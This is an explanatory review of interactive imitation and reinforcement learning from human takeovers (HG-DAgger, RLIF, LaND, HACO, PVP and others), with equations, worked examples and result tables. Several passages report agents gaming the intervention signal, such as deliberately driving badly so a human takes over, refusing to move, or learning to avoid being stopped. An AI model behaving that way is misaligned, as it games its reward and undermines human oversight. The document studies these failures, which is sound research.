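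executed action = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o),

where π_H is the human's policy and π_N the learner's. The human responds to the full state x, while the learner has only an observation o of it.

The software keeps labels only from the steps on which the human is in control, so the training data excludes the learner's own driving, including whatever led to the takeover. Each label pairs the learner's observation with the human's action. At the end of the round, the researchers add the new labels to all the earlier ones and train the next policy on the combined set.

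DAgger's guarantee assumes labels in all the states the learner visits, so it does not apply to HG-DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues do not prove another. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* points out that takeover data teach the learner how to recover from errors but not how to stay where it should be. HG-DAgger's initial demonstrations have to teach that. The method also relies on the human for safety during training, and Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable wherever people cannot recognise danger and react quickly enough.

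### A doubt score from the timing of takeovers

Takeovers also provide information about which states are dangerous. Kelly and colleagues build the learner as an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all perform the same task. In familiar states the networks give similar outputs, while in states with little training data their outputs diverge. The doubt score measures this spread:

doubt(o) = ‖diag(C)‖₂,

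where C is the covariance matrix of the ensemble's outputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each output, and the score is the length of that list treated as a vector. If the variance is 0.03 for steering and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05.

Each time the human takes over, the software logs the doubt at that moment. After training, it sets the threshold τ to the mean of the last quarter of the logged values, such as the last ten of 40. It uses only the later takeovers because they occur under policies that resemble the finished one, and it averages several so that the threshold depends less on any single decision to take over.

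During training the doubt score controls nothing, because the human alone decides when to step in. Kelly and colleagues propose that a finished system could use the score to decide when to hand over to a more cautious controller. This could miss some moments when a handover is needed. Networks that agree on a wrong action produce low doubt. Also, because τ is an average, some of the late takeovers will normally have begun at a doubt below τ, so an automatic gate set at τ would not have triggered a handover at those moments.

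### The driving experiment

The learner had to drive along a two-lane, one-way road and weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart. It received its position, heading and speed, and its distances from the lane edges and from the next car in each lane. It controlled steering and speed.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behaviour cloning. All three started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human labels, and then trained for five more rounds of about 2,000 labels each. HG-DAgger's last round produced fewer because the car by then avoided most situations that needed a takeover. For DAgger, β started at 0.85 and fell to about 0.44 by the fifth round.

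In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as β fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the steering seemed to respond less and less, but they did not test this separately.

They then tested whether doubt predicts danger by starting the simulated car in states above and below the threshold. Both groups came from the same moderate range of positions, angles and speeds, so the high-doubt starts were not simply extreme ones. The car had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from low-doubt states, compared with 7.5 collisions and 12.1 departures from high-doubt states, roughly 12 and 20 times as many. The threshold was also close to the best value for separating free road from obstacles and off-road areas in 40 random layouts. Doubt therefore helped identify the more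 dangerous states, but the car was still far from safe in low-doubt states, where it collided about once every 1.6 kilometres.

The researchers repeated the training on a real car, with a simulated road and obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the final test, HG-DAgger had no collisions or road departures, DAgger had one of each, and behaviour cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the small amount of vehicle data limits the statistical significance of these results, and treat them mainly as a reason for further trials. Judging from the reported rates, the DAgger and cloned policies drove only about a kilometre each. A car that averaged 0.6 collisions per kilometre would have a slightly better than even chance of covering that distance without one. The test therefore gives some reason to prefer HG-DAgger to cloning, but is weak evidence on whether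 it beats DAgger.

### Gentler and earlier corrections

Since 2025, several methods have changed what happens during a takeover. A sudden switch from robot to human control can jolt the arm into states that neither the demonstrations nor the policy would have reached. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the switch by fitting a handle to the robot. The policy keeps running while a person pushes the arm, and force sensors record how hard they push. A small additional network learns these adjustments and adds them to the original policy's output. With 50 correction episodes per task, this improved success rates by over 50% at flipping up books on a shelf and fitting a belt onto two pulleys.

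Unlike HG-DAgger, this system also keeps the stretches in which the human does nothing and labels them as adjustments of zero. Without them, the additional network might make corrections where none are needed. But Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BlenDAgger* that including unassisted stretches made their policies worse on real robots, probably because the robots performed poorly on their own.

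BlenDAgger executes a weighted mixture of the human's action and the policy's, then trains the policy on that mixture. The human's share grows when the two actions differ, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the human pushes the controls harder. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot put a can in a cupboard in 14 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 under HG-DAgger. It scooped almonds into a bag in 10 of 20 attempts, compared with 3 of 20. On an easier simulated task, both methods levelled off at about 90% success.

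Operators can also take over before the robot makes a mistake. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the space around it. The operator takes over when the plan looks wrong, and the system keeps displaying new plans until one looks acceptable. Training then teaches the policy to favour the human's actions over the rejected plans. With five correction episodes per condition, the mean success rate was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger with ordinary late takeovers. For a large pretrained robot model, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%.

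These comparisons change both the timing of the takeover and the training objective. When Jiang and colleagues changed one at a time, early takeovers on their own gave no consistent benefit:

| Training objective and correction data | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, late takeovers | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger, early takeovers | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
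| HG-DAgger, both kinds | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| New objective, late takeovers | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| New objective, early takeovers | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| New objective, both kinds | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Each of the four tasks had 25 attempts per condition, so a difference of four percentage points on a task amounts to one attempt. The best versions of the new method and HG-DAgger performed almost equally on average. HG-DAgger benefited from training on both kinds of correction, while the new objective failed badly on the mixture, and the paper does not establish why.

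Early takeovers had a clearer effect on how the robots moved. Policies trained on late corrections often performed recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Early corrections made these unnecessary recoveries about a tenth as common, which fits the criticism that HG-DAgger mainly teaches recovery.

*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) returns to having the teacher label decisions without taking control, but for larger decisions, such as where a robot should grasp an object. A person can judge these without feeling the controls. When the learner is uncertain, it displays its plan, and the teacher can approve it, replace it or relabel it as correct for a different instruction. For example, if the instruction was to pick up the red cup and the learner plans to pick up the blue one, the teacher can relabel the plan as an example for "blue cup". Approved plans also enter the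 dataset, so the learner keeps examples of what it already does well.

This scheme is robot-gated, as are *Reward-DAgger* (2026), *TimelyDAgger* (2026) and *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026).

### What follows from having no reward

HG-DAgger trains the learner to match the human's actions in the recorded states. This objective neither rewards nor penalizes takeovers, so the learner has no incentive to prevent them, to hide problems from the overseer, or to drift off the road to be rescued. Takeovers become rarer only because the learner gets better at copying the human. Researchers could still introduce a preference for fewer takeovers by keeping whichever trained policy had needed the least help.

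Without a reward, the learner also depends on the quality of its expert. Both of Ross and colleagues' bounds compare the learner's performance with the expert's, J(π*), and Foster and colleagues stress that the expert need not be optimal. The learner may outperform the expert by averaging out random mistakes, but it has no way to identify which of the expert's consistent habits are bad.

*Physical AI* notes that adding corrections to the dataset helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. In a study by Smith and colleagues, 14 people with little experience of robot arms supplied the corrections. On the almond task, training HG-DAgger on their data reduced the success rate to 0%, both for the original policy and for one that experts had already improved. Blending did better, perhaps because the policy's share of each action diluted the human's errors, but it gained less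 from these corrections than from expert ones.

To surpass a poor teacher reliably, a learner needs a measure of success other than the teacher's actions. Takeovers can serve as that measure, and Luijkx and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning methods that treat them as negative rewards. One such method is RLIF, which its developers compared directly with HG-DAgger.

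## How can the moment of intervention serve as a reward?

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An imitation learner trained on this takeover would learn to make emergency stops, although a good driver would have slowed down much earlier. The late braking is a poor action to imitate, but the driver's need to step in shows that something had already gone wrong.

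RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, uses the decision to intervene as a reward signal. Saunders and colleagues had penalized blocked actions in games that already had scores. In RLIF, the intervention penalty is the only reward, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task.

### How blame travels backwards

The human takes over and hands back control as in HG-DAgger, but the software keeps every transition and labels it with a reward. The last transition before each intervention gets −1, and all others get 0, including those under human control.

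RLIF trains on all these transitions with an off-policy algorithm. It values the human's actions in the same way as the agent's own, by whether further interventions follow, rather than assuming that the human's actions were right.

The penalty also lowers the value of earlier transitions, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. If no other intervention follows, the last transition before the takeover has a value of −1. The transition before that has a reward of 0, so its value is 0.99 × −1, or −0.99. The penalty shrinks to −0.90 ten steps earlier and −0.37 a hundred steps earlier. The agent can therefore learn to avoid situations that lead to an intervention, as well as the final action before it.

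Earlier steps keep this blame only while the agent would still go on to cause the intervention. Suppose a car is 50 steps from a collision and has room to slow down gently. Once the agent has learned to do so, the value of that position rises back towards 0. The penalty then stays mainly on choices after which an intervention is hard to avoid. Discounting also gives the agent a mild reason to postpone any intervention it cannot prevent.

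A slow reaction makes it harder for the agent to learn which action caused the intervention, because the −1 falls on whatever it was doing when the human stepped in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) tested this on a simulated lander with an automated overseer that could only stop the episode. Without a delay, RLIF landed successfully in 62% of attempts. Delays of 4 to 20 steps reduced this to between 27% and 46%, but results varied too much between runs to rank those delays. With a delay of 32 steps, success fell to 1%.

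The learning algorithm also needs an assumption about what would have happened after a stop. If it treats the stop as the true end of the task, the target for the last transition is −1. If it treats the stop as a break in the recording, it adds γ times the estimated value of the next state to that −1. Pronovost and colleagues recommend treating the stop as a break.

One experiment fine-tuned a lander agent with no penalty for intervention, using a method that should have left its original policy unchanged. When training treated each stop as the true end of the episode, the agent still learned to avoid being stopped and its success rate collapsed, because losing the return it could have earned afterwards acted as a punishment.

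### When does avoiding interventions produce good behaviour?

An agent that is never interrupted gets a return of 0, the best possible under RLIF, whatever else it does. Whether it also performs the task depends on when the overseer intervenes. Luo and colleagues describe their simulated overseer with the rule

P(intervention in s) = β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

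Here π(s) is the agent's action and π_exp(s) is what the expert would have done. Q_ref is the overseer's estimate of how good each action is, and δ is the shortfall the overseer tolerates. With β = 0.95, the overseer interrupts 95% of actions that fall short by more than δ and, by mistake, 5% of the rest. In practice, a relative threshold worked well, where the overseer was likely to intervene if the agent's action was worth less than 97% of the expert's.

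Under the rule, an expert can be better at judging actions than at performing them, because Q_ref can come from a reference policy, π_ref, that is much better than the expert's own. For example, a passenger may recognise bad parking without being able to park.

The theory then limits how far the resulting policy, π̃, can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V(π̃) ≤ min{V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp} + δε/(1 − γ).

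Each V is an average return measured by the true task reward, which the agent is never given. V* is the return of the best policy, V_ref that of the reference policy and V_exp that of the expert. The first term on the right is how far the better of the reference policy and the expert falls short of the best policy.

The second term allows for mistakes the overseer tolerates. The error rate ε is the larger of two shares of the learner's states, those in which its action differs from the expert's and those in which it differs from the reference policy's. The factor 1/(1 − γ) adds up the tolerated shortfalls over time and equals 100 when γ is 0.99.

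For example, suppose the best policy earns 90 points, the reference policy 85 and the expert 60. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the second term is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10. The learned policy can earn at most 5 + 10 points less than the best policy, so it earns at least 75. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses only the expert's shortfall, so the gap can be as large as 30 + 10 points and the guarantee is 50.

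The bound assumes that interventions track poor actions, which requires β to be above 0.5, and that the expert's own behaviour would not trigger an intervention. The second assumption holds automatically in the simulation, apart from false alarms, because the rule compares the agent's action with the expert's. But a person guiding a robot arm with a clumsy controller might make movements they would have interrupted if the robot had made them.

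The second assumption also weakens the guarantee. If the expert never triggers an intervention, an exact copy of the expert gets a perfect score under RLIF, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the reference policy's 85 points to the expert's 60. The bound accounts for this because such a copy would disagree with the reference policy more often, which raises ε. The bound does not guarantee that the agent will surpass a poor expert.

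Luo and colleagues conclude from the two bounds that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But a smaller maximum shortfall does not prove that a method does better on every task. Their one-state example, in which both methods fall short by exactly the amount their bounds allow, shows only that the bounds can be reached.

Pronovost and colleagues test more directly whether interventions are informative enough. They consider all the policies that minimize interventions and measure the largest difference in task return between any two. If the overseer interrupts every departure from the optimal action, only the optimal policy remains and the difference is zero. If the overseer interrupts only one dangerous action, many policies remain, including some that never attempt the task, so RLIF can lower the intervention rate and still fail at the task.

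### What the simulated experiments found

In the simplest experiment, an agent had to cross a six-by-six grid along one route. A reward that the agent never saw penalized every square off the route. After 20 rounds of interventions, the agent followed the route from start to goal. Luo and colleagues used an exact planning method, so the result shows that the intervention signal can be sufficient when there are no learning errors.

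The harder tasks involved a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a robotic hand that rotates a pen. For each task, the researchers trained simulated experts at three levels of skill. The pen scores are success rates, while a score of 100 for walking and hopping corresponds to a strong reference policy.

| Task and expert | RLIF, value-based interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
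|---|---|---|---|
| Pen rotation, average of three experts | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Pen rotation, weakest expert (about 10%) | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
| Walking, average of three experts | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| Walking, weakest expert (about 20%) | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopping, average of three experts | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |
| Hopping, weakest expert (about 15%) | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |

Value-based interventions follow the rule above, while random ones come at moments unrelated to the quality of the agent's behaviour, so the −1 doesn't indicate which actions were poor. The difference in score between the two conditions therefore suggests how much the timing contributes. It averaged about 43 points for the pen, 37 for walking and 18 for hopping. Timing mattered most when the expert was weak. With the strongest expert, the walker scored 109.0 with value-based interventions and 106.5 with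 random ones.

RLIF with random interventions still beat HG-DAgger on average in walking and hopping, so the timing of interventions cannot explain the whole advantage. Part of the advantage may come from the starting data. The replay buffer began with 10 walking or 50 hopping episodes from expert-quality recordings, all with a reward of 0, the highest available. The agent had these examples of skilled, apparently intervention-free behaviour before a weak expert made any corrections.

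HG-DAgger first trained on the same recordings, but it averaged 48.7 in hopping, well below the 64.8 from cloning the recordings alone. The weak experts' corrections probably made the imitation learner worse, much as novices' corrections did in the almond-scooping experiments of Smith and colleagues.

The comparison also gave RLIF a better-informed overseer. RLIF's interventions depended on the estimated value of the agent's actions, while HG-DAgger's depended on how far those actions differed from the expert's. On the walking task, RLIF's average score fell from 103.8 to 74.6 and then to 50.4 when Luo and colleagues took the value estimates from weaker policies. That was still above HG-DAgger's 36.8, although the results varied widely between runs.

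The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. Luo and colleagues present RLIF as a way of labelling data that can work with many algorithms. They used RLPD, which combines recorded data with new experience. With IQL instead, value-based interventions averaged only 43.3 for the pen, 38.5 for walking and 26.9 for hopping.

### Trials on a real robot arm

An operator then used a 3D mouse to supervise a real robot arm. When the operator touched the mouse, they took control of the arm, and the software gave the preceding transition a negative reward. In one task, the arm had to use camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. A reward for the cloth task would be hard to program because the software would have to measure the cloth's shape.

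Peg insertion reached a 100% success rate after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes including resets and pauses. Cloth unfolding reached 95% after seven rounds. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and a policy with a true success rate of 90% could plausibly succeed in all 20.

These tasks suit the way RLIF carries penalties back to earlier actions. The arm acted ten times a second and each attempt lasted at most 50 steps, so a penalty at the end would still count as about −0.61 at the first step. Training also started from five imperfect demonstrations, so the arm did not have to search completely at random.

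### Predicting the intervention instead

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) describes an earlier robot system that learned to predict interventions and plan actions to avoid them. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot as it drove along pavements. The person disengaged the software when the robot hit something, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to, then steered it back and let it continue.

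The system, also called LaND, trains a network that takes a camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands and predicts the probability that the robot will be disengaged at each future step. A planner compares thousands of sequences, chooses the one with the lowest total probability, carries out its first command and plans again. It can also account for a desired direction at junctions, but the experiments had no junctions and did not use this.

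LaND penalizes a predicted disengagement for every step from when it occurs to the end of the predicted sequence, because during training it assumes that a disengaged robot stays disengaged for the rest of the sequence. In a sequence of eight steps, a disengagement predicted with certainty at the third step adds a penalty of 6, and one at the seventh adds 2, so the planner prefers paths that stay clear for longer. Events after the sequence ends don't affect the planner's choice, whereas RLIF's discounting gradually reduces the weight of later events.

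The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements, or one about every nine metres. Disengagements were rare among the recorded steps, so half of the examples in each training batch came from sequences that ended in one. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot travelled an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a cloned policy and 2.0 metres for a reinforcement-learning system.

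That last system received a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, almost the same as in RLIF. Its failure shows that the reward alone does not ensure learning. But the failure is weak evidence against learning directly from such a reward, because Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the system without its original code and train it on a fixed dataset that other policies had helped to collect.

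In a separate test, LaND averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements on another 1.3 kilometres of pavement. After training on data from that drive, it averaged 218.3 metres over the same stretch. Those averages mean about 13 and 6 disengagements, so the sample is small. The second drive also does not show how well the improvement would carry over to a new street.

LaND worked without a task reward partly because its policy chose only the robot's heading, so the robot could not avoid disengagements by standing still. Another reason is that the task consisted mostly of staying on the pavement and away from obstacles.

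### Smaller penalties alongside a task reward

Recent systems supplement a task reward with the intervention signal. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept RLIF's −1 penalty for intervention but added +10 for success, after finding that RLIF without a task reward soon deteriorated and that human timing is inconsistent. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) made the penalty much smaller and spread it over several steps.

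Res-HIL starts with a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and keeps it frozen. A second network learns a correction, called a residual, which the robot adds to the frozen policy's action. The residual starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves like the cloned policy. When the human takes over, the human's action replaces the combined action.

The software subtracts a penalty from the rewards of the three transitions before an intervention:

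new reward = old reward − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ,

where i is 0 for the last transition, 1 for the one before and 2 for the one before that. The penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. At seven actions per second, they cover a little under half a second. They shrink because the link between an action and the intervention becomes less certain further back. Ordinary discounting, here with γ = 0.97, then carries some of the blame to earlier steps.

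Only the first two interventions in an episode bring a penalty, which limits the total to about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success and a penalty of 2 for failure. The cap keeps frequent interventions early in training from outweighing the task reward, but later interventions in the same episode carry no direct penalty.

Res-HIL penalizes what the agent did before an intervention, but unlike RLIF, it also trains the agent to copy the human. During a takeover, it trains the residual to match the difference between the human's action and the frozen policy's action.

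Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm in five task settings. They trained for 20 minutes on the easier peg task and 45 minutes on the others, repeated each training run three times, and tested every policy from 50 starting positions. HIL-SERL, their main comparison, learns from a task reward and from human takeovers but does not penalize the takeovers.

| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
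|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 20 demonstrations | 36% | 28% | 44% | 46% | 70% |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 84% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| HIL-SERL, after 10 minutes | 90% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| HIL-SERL, final | 100% | 94% | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| Res-HIL, after 10 minutes | 100% | 64% | 50% | 66% | 92% |
| Res-HIL, final | 100% | 96% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The two methods differed most on the cable tasks, where the robot had to route a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. HIL-SERL never succeeded at these. Its policy had to learn the whole sequence, while Res-HIL started with a policy that already succeeded in at least about half of its attempts. On the hard peg task, the two methods performed almost equally well by the end, and Res-HIL's advantage was mainly that it learned faster.

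HIL-SERL's successful attempts were faster than Res-HIL's on all three insertion tasks. On the vent task they took about 2 seconds, compared with 6 for Res-HIL, perhaps because Res-HIL's training objective favours small changes to a slow original policy.

Res-HIL used fewer demonstrations than the stronger cloned policies but did not clearly take less working time. Recording 100 cable demonstrations took about an hour. At the same pace, 20 would take about 12 minutes, and adding 45 minutes of supervised training brings the total to about 57 minutes. However, much of Res-HIL's improvement came early, and the operator controlled the robot for only part of the training.

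To find out which components mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time on the easier peg task. The full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without starting the residual at zero, it took 16 minutes. Without the intervention penalty, it had reached 92% when training stopped after 30 minutes, and the operator still had to intervene regularly. Without the objective for copying human actions, it reached 20% in the same time.

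The penalty has a striking effect for its size, possibly because it arrives within half a second of a mistake, whereas the success reward comes only at the end of an attempt. But removing the copied actions did far more damage than removing the penalty, which seems to conflict with RLIF's claim that the timing of an intervention can be enough. The two findings are compatible if Res-HIL's operators corrected the robot well, since RLIF's advantage over imitation was greatest when the corrections were poor. Res-HIL did not vary the operator's skill, and it tested the removals only on its easiest task.

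## How can a takeover serve as a preference or a constraint?

RLIF's reward depends only on when the human intervenes. Several other methods also compare the human's action with the one the agent proposed.

### What a single takeover implies

In an invented example, an agent is driving a simulated car at 36 km/h towards a traffic cone 15 metres ahead. Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and one for the pedals, from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). The agent proposes (0, 0.5), which would accelerate the car straight ahead. The human takes over with (−0.3, −0.4), steering left and braking, and drives for two seconds, or 20 steps, before letting go.

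A human's takeover from a driving agent supports three conclusions. The first is that the human's action is better than the agent's in that state. The second is that the agent's action is unacceptable, which is a stronger claim because a person may prefer one of two safe actions. The third is that the agent's driving before the takeover was acceptable, since the human watched it and did not intervene.

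*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) treats a takeover as explicit feedback and the absence of one as implicit feedback. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) also treats a lack of intervention as a sign that the agent's behaviour matches human preferences. This implicit approval covers most of the data once takeovers become rare, but it is unreliable when the human is slow or distracted and leaves mistakes uncorrected.

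### A cost for disagreeing with the human

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced, learns without a task reward. During a takeover, the software records both the human's action, a_h, and the action the agent would have taken, a_n. HACO uses these pairs to learn a proxy value, a Q-function that stands in for the missing reward. It does so by minimising

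(y − Q(s, executed action))² + I · [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)],

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The part in square brackets lowers the value of the agent's action and raises the value of the human's. The squared part carries these values back to earlier steps. Its target y is γ times the value of the agent's next action, plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

An agent that maximised only this proxy value would have a reason to get into trouble. The value reflects how the human and the agent drive together, and a takeover leads to a run of highly valued human actions. HACO therefore subtracts an intervention cost, its version of an intervention penalty:

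C = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖).

The cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions. It ranges from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they are opposite. In the cone example, the dot product is −0.2 and each action has a length of 0.5, so the cosine is −0.8 and the cost is 1.8. Only the first step of a takeover has a cost. A second Q-function estimates the total of future costs, and the policy maximises the proxy value minus that total, again with a bonus for varied behaviour.

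The cosine cost allows for slow human reactions. If the agent had already begun to steer left and brake, with (−0.15, −0.2), by the time the human took over, the cost would be 0, whereas a flat cost of 1 would punish a correct action. However, because the cosine does not depend on the strength of an action, the cost is also 0 when the agent brakes half as hard as the human thought necessary.

Li and colleagues tested HACO with a real person supervising the agent in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, of which the human drove 8,316. The car crashed about 30 times during training. On new roads with no human supervising, it reached its destination in 83% of episodes. The best ordinary reinforcement learner, which received a task reward and a penalty for crashes, reached 82%, but only after a million steps and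 about 2,770 crashes.

The HACO agent was much less safe on its own than this record suggests. It averaged 0.79 crashes per test episode, compared with 0.16 for the human expert. It also drove slowly and often yielded, which Li and colleagues attribute to the human's habit of slowing the car down to rescue it.

The researchers then changed the method or the human's behaviour, one at a time:

| Version of HACO | Success in test | Behaviour in test |
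|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83% | Cautious driving |
| No intervention cost | 0% | Drove straight towards the edge of the road |
| Flat cost of 1 per takeover | 0% | Never left the starting point |
| Fewer, longer takeovers | 40% | Not described |

Without the cost, the agent learned to make the human take over all the time. With a flat cost, it avoided takeovers by not driving, which the researchers attribute to badly timed interventions that punished correct actions. Each changed version ran only once, but a fall from 83% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. The result for longer takeovers is less certain, though it makes sense because only the first step of each takeover has a cost, so fewer takeovers provide less information about which actions to avoid.

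HACO also ran in CARLA, another driving simulator, where the agent's input was a top-down image of the road. After 8,000 steps and ten minutes of training, it succeeded in 35% of test episodes in a new town. A standard reinforcement learner needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate.

### Opposite values for the two actions

Proxy value propagation (PVP), the method of Peng and colleagues, has no separate intervention cost. It gives the human's action a value of +1 and the overridden action a value of −1 by minimising

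(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The cone takeover provides 20 such pairs, one for each step of human control. For every step in the records, including those on which the agent drove, PVP also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²,

where a is the executed action and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. This is ordinary Q-learning with a reward of zero, and it spreads the fixed values to the rest of the data.

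The formula mainly passes positive values back to earlier steps. The agent's last step before the takeover leads to a state where the best action, the human's, is worth about +1. Once the agent has learned to choose that action there, the step before it gets a value of about 0.99, with γ = 0.99. RLIF would give the same step a reward of −1. PVP thus teaches the agent how to swerve around the cone, but gives it little reason to keep its distance beforehand.

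Q-learning cannot fully use a reward of +1 for each human action and −1 for each overridden one. The overridden action never took effect, so nobody knows which state would have followed, and the −1 has to be dropped. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues found that an agent trained with only the +1 learned nothing useful, however much the human helped. It always behaved badly so that the human would always take control.

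This is because rewards add up over the steps of a takeover. At +1 per step, the 20-step takeover would earn about 18 points of discounted reward, and a longer one would earn more. PVP uses fixed values instead, so a takeover of any length leads to a value of about 1.

Real people supervised every training run that involved a human. Peng and colleagues trained PVP and HACO in MetaDrive with three control devices, for 40,000 steps each. The table also includes the original HACO result.

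| Method and device | Human steps | Crashes in training | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO, wheel (Li and colleagues, 30,000 steps) | 8,316 | 30 | 83% |
| HACO, wheel | 21,200 | 42 | 36% |
| HACO, keyboard | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| HACO, gamepad | 28,400 | 55 | 0% |
| PVP, wheel | 10,300 | 12 | 81% |
| PVP, keyboard | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |
| PVP, gamepad | 7,400 | 21 | 92% |

PVP did better than HACO with every device and needed less human driving. But HACO's result fell from 83% in the original study to 36% in the later one, with the same kind of device. All three of HACO's developers also worked on the later study, so unfamiliarity with the method cannot explain the drop. Most of the later results come from single runs, and Peng and colleagues reported the best version of the policy from each run, which tends to inflate the figures. A result obtained with one supervisor may depend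 as much on that person as on the algorithm.

Another set of experiments, in CARLA, separated the parts of PVP. The agent saw the same town in training and in testing.

| Version of PVP | Human steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 73% |
| With a task reward added | 4,400 | 47% |
| Without the data from the agent's own driving | 4,200 | 33% |
| Human and agent data not in equal shares | 2,800 | 33% |
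| Without fixed limits on the values | 8,000 | 27% |
| With random variation in the agent's actions | 12,300 | 20% |

Discarding the steps in which the agent drove itself more than halved the success rate. This supports the use of implicit approval, but those steps also contain information about how the car moves. Approval may therefore account for only part of the difference. Random variation made the car swerve unpredictably, and its supervisors struggled to react in time.

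In the action game Grand Theft Auto V, an agent trained with PVP learned to drive a set of routes in 16 minutes, and 1,200 of the 20,000 steps came from a human. PVP also worked on a grid puzzle in which the agent had to open a door using a handful of separate actions instead of continuous steering.

Peng and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the car does something the human would object to during training. If m is the share of steps on which the human overlooks a bad action, e is the human's own error rate and p is the share of steps on which the human drives, the discounted number of violations is at most

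(m + e · p) / (1 − γ).

For example, with m = 0.2%, e = 1%, p = 30% and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5. The formula does not include the agent's skill, so safety during training depends entirely on the human. The limit does not apply once the human has left.

### Preferences about states the car has not reached

HACO and PVP compare the human's action with the agent's only in states where the human was in control. An early takeover keeps the car out of the most dangerous states, so the agent gets no examples of what to do in them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predicted states to supply these missing examples.

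Before the agent acts, the system calculates where the car would go if the agent repeated its proposed action for the next H steps, and displays that path. If the human sees trouble ahead, they take over for those H steps. Otherwise the agent continues. After a takeover, the system assumes the human would also prefer their own action, a_h, to the agent's, a_n, in each of the first L predicted states. The preference horizon, L, cannot exceed H.

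In the cone example, the car covers about a metre per step. With L = 5, the software records a preference for steering left and braking at about 14, 13, 12, 11 and 10 metres from the cone. The human never drove through this sequence of states, but steering left and braking is still sensible there. With L = 20, some of the predicted states would lie beyond the cone, where the same swerve could take the car off the road.

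Training uses these preferences directly, with no Q-function. For each predicted state, it minimises

−log [π(a_h)ᵝ / (π(a_h)ᵝ + π(a_n)ᵝ)],

where π(a) is the probability, or for continuous actions the probability density, that the policy gives to action a, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the policy considers both actions equally likely and 0.11 when the human's action is nine times as likely. This requires only that the policy favour the human's action over the agent's. A second term, −log π(a_h), makes the policy copy the human in the states where the human really acted.

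Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the agent's performance and the human's depends on three errors: the mismatch between the states the agent visits and those in the preference data, preferences that are wrong because the human would no longer choose a_h in the predicted state, and ordinary training error. A longer horizon can reduce the mismatch by covering more risky states, but it makes more preferences wrong. The best horizon L therefore depends on how quickly the right action changes, so a horizon that suits a straight road may be too long for a junction.

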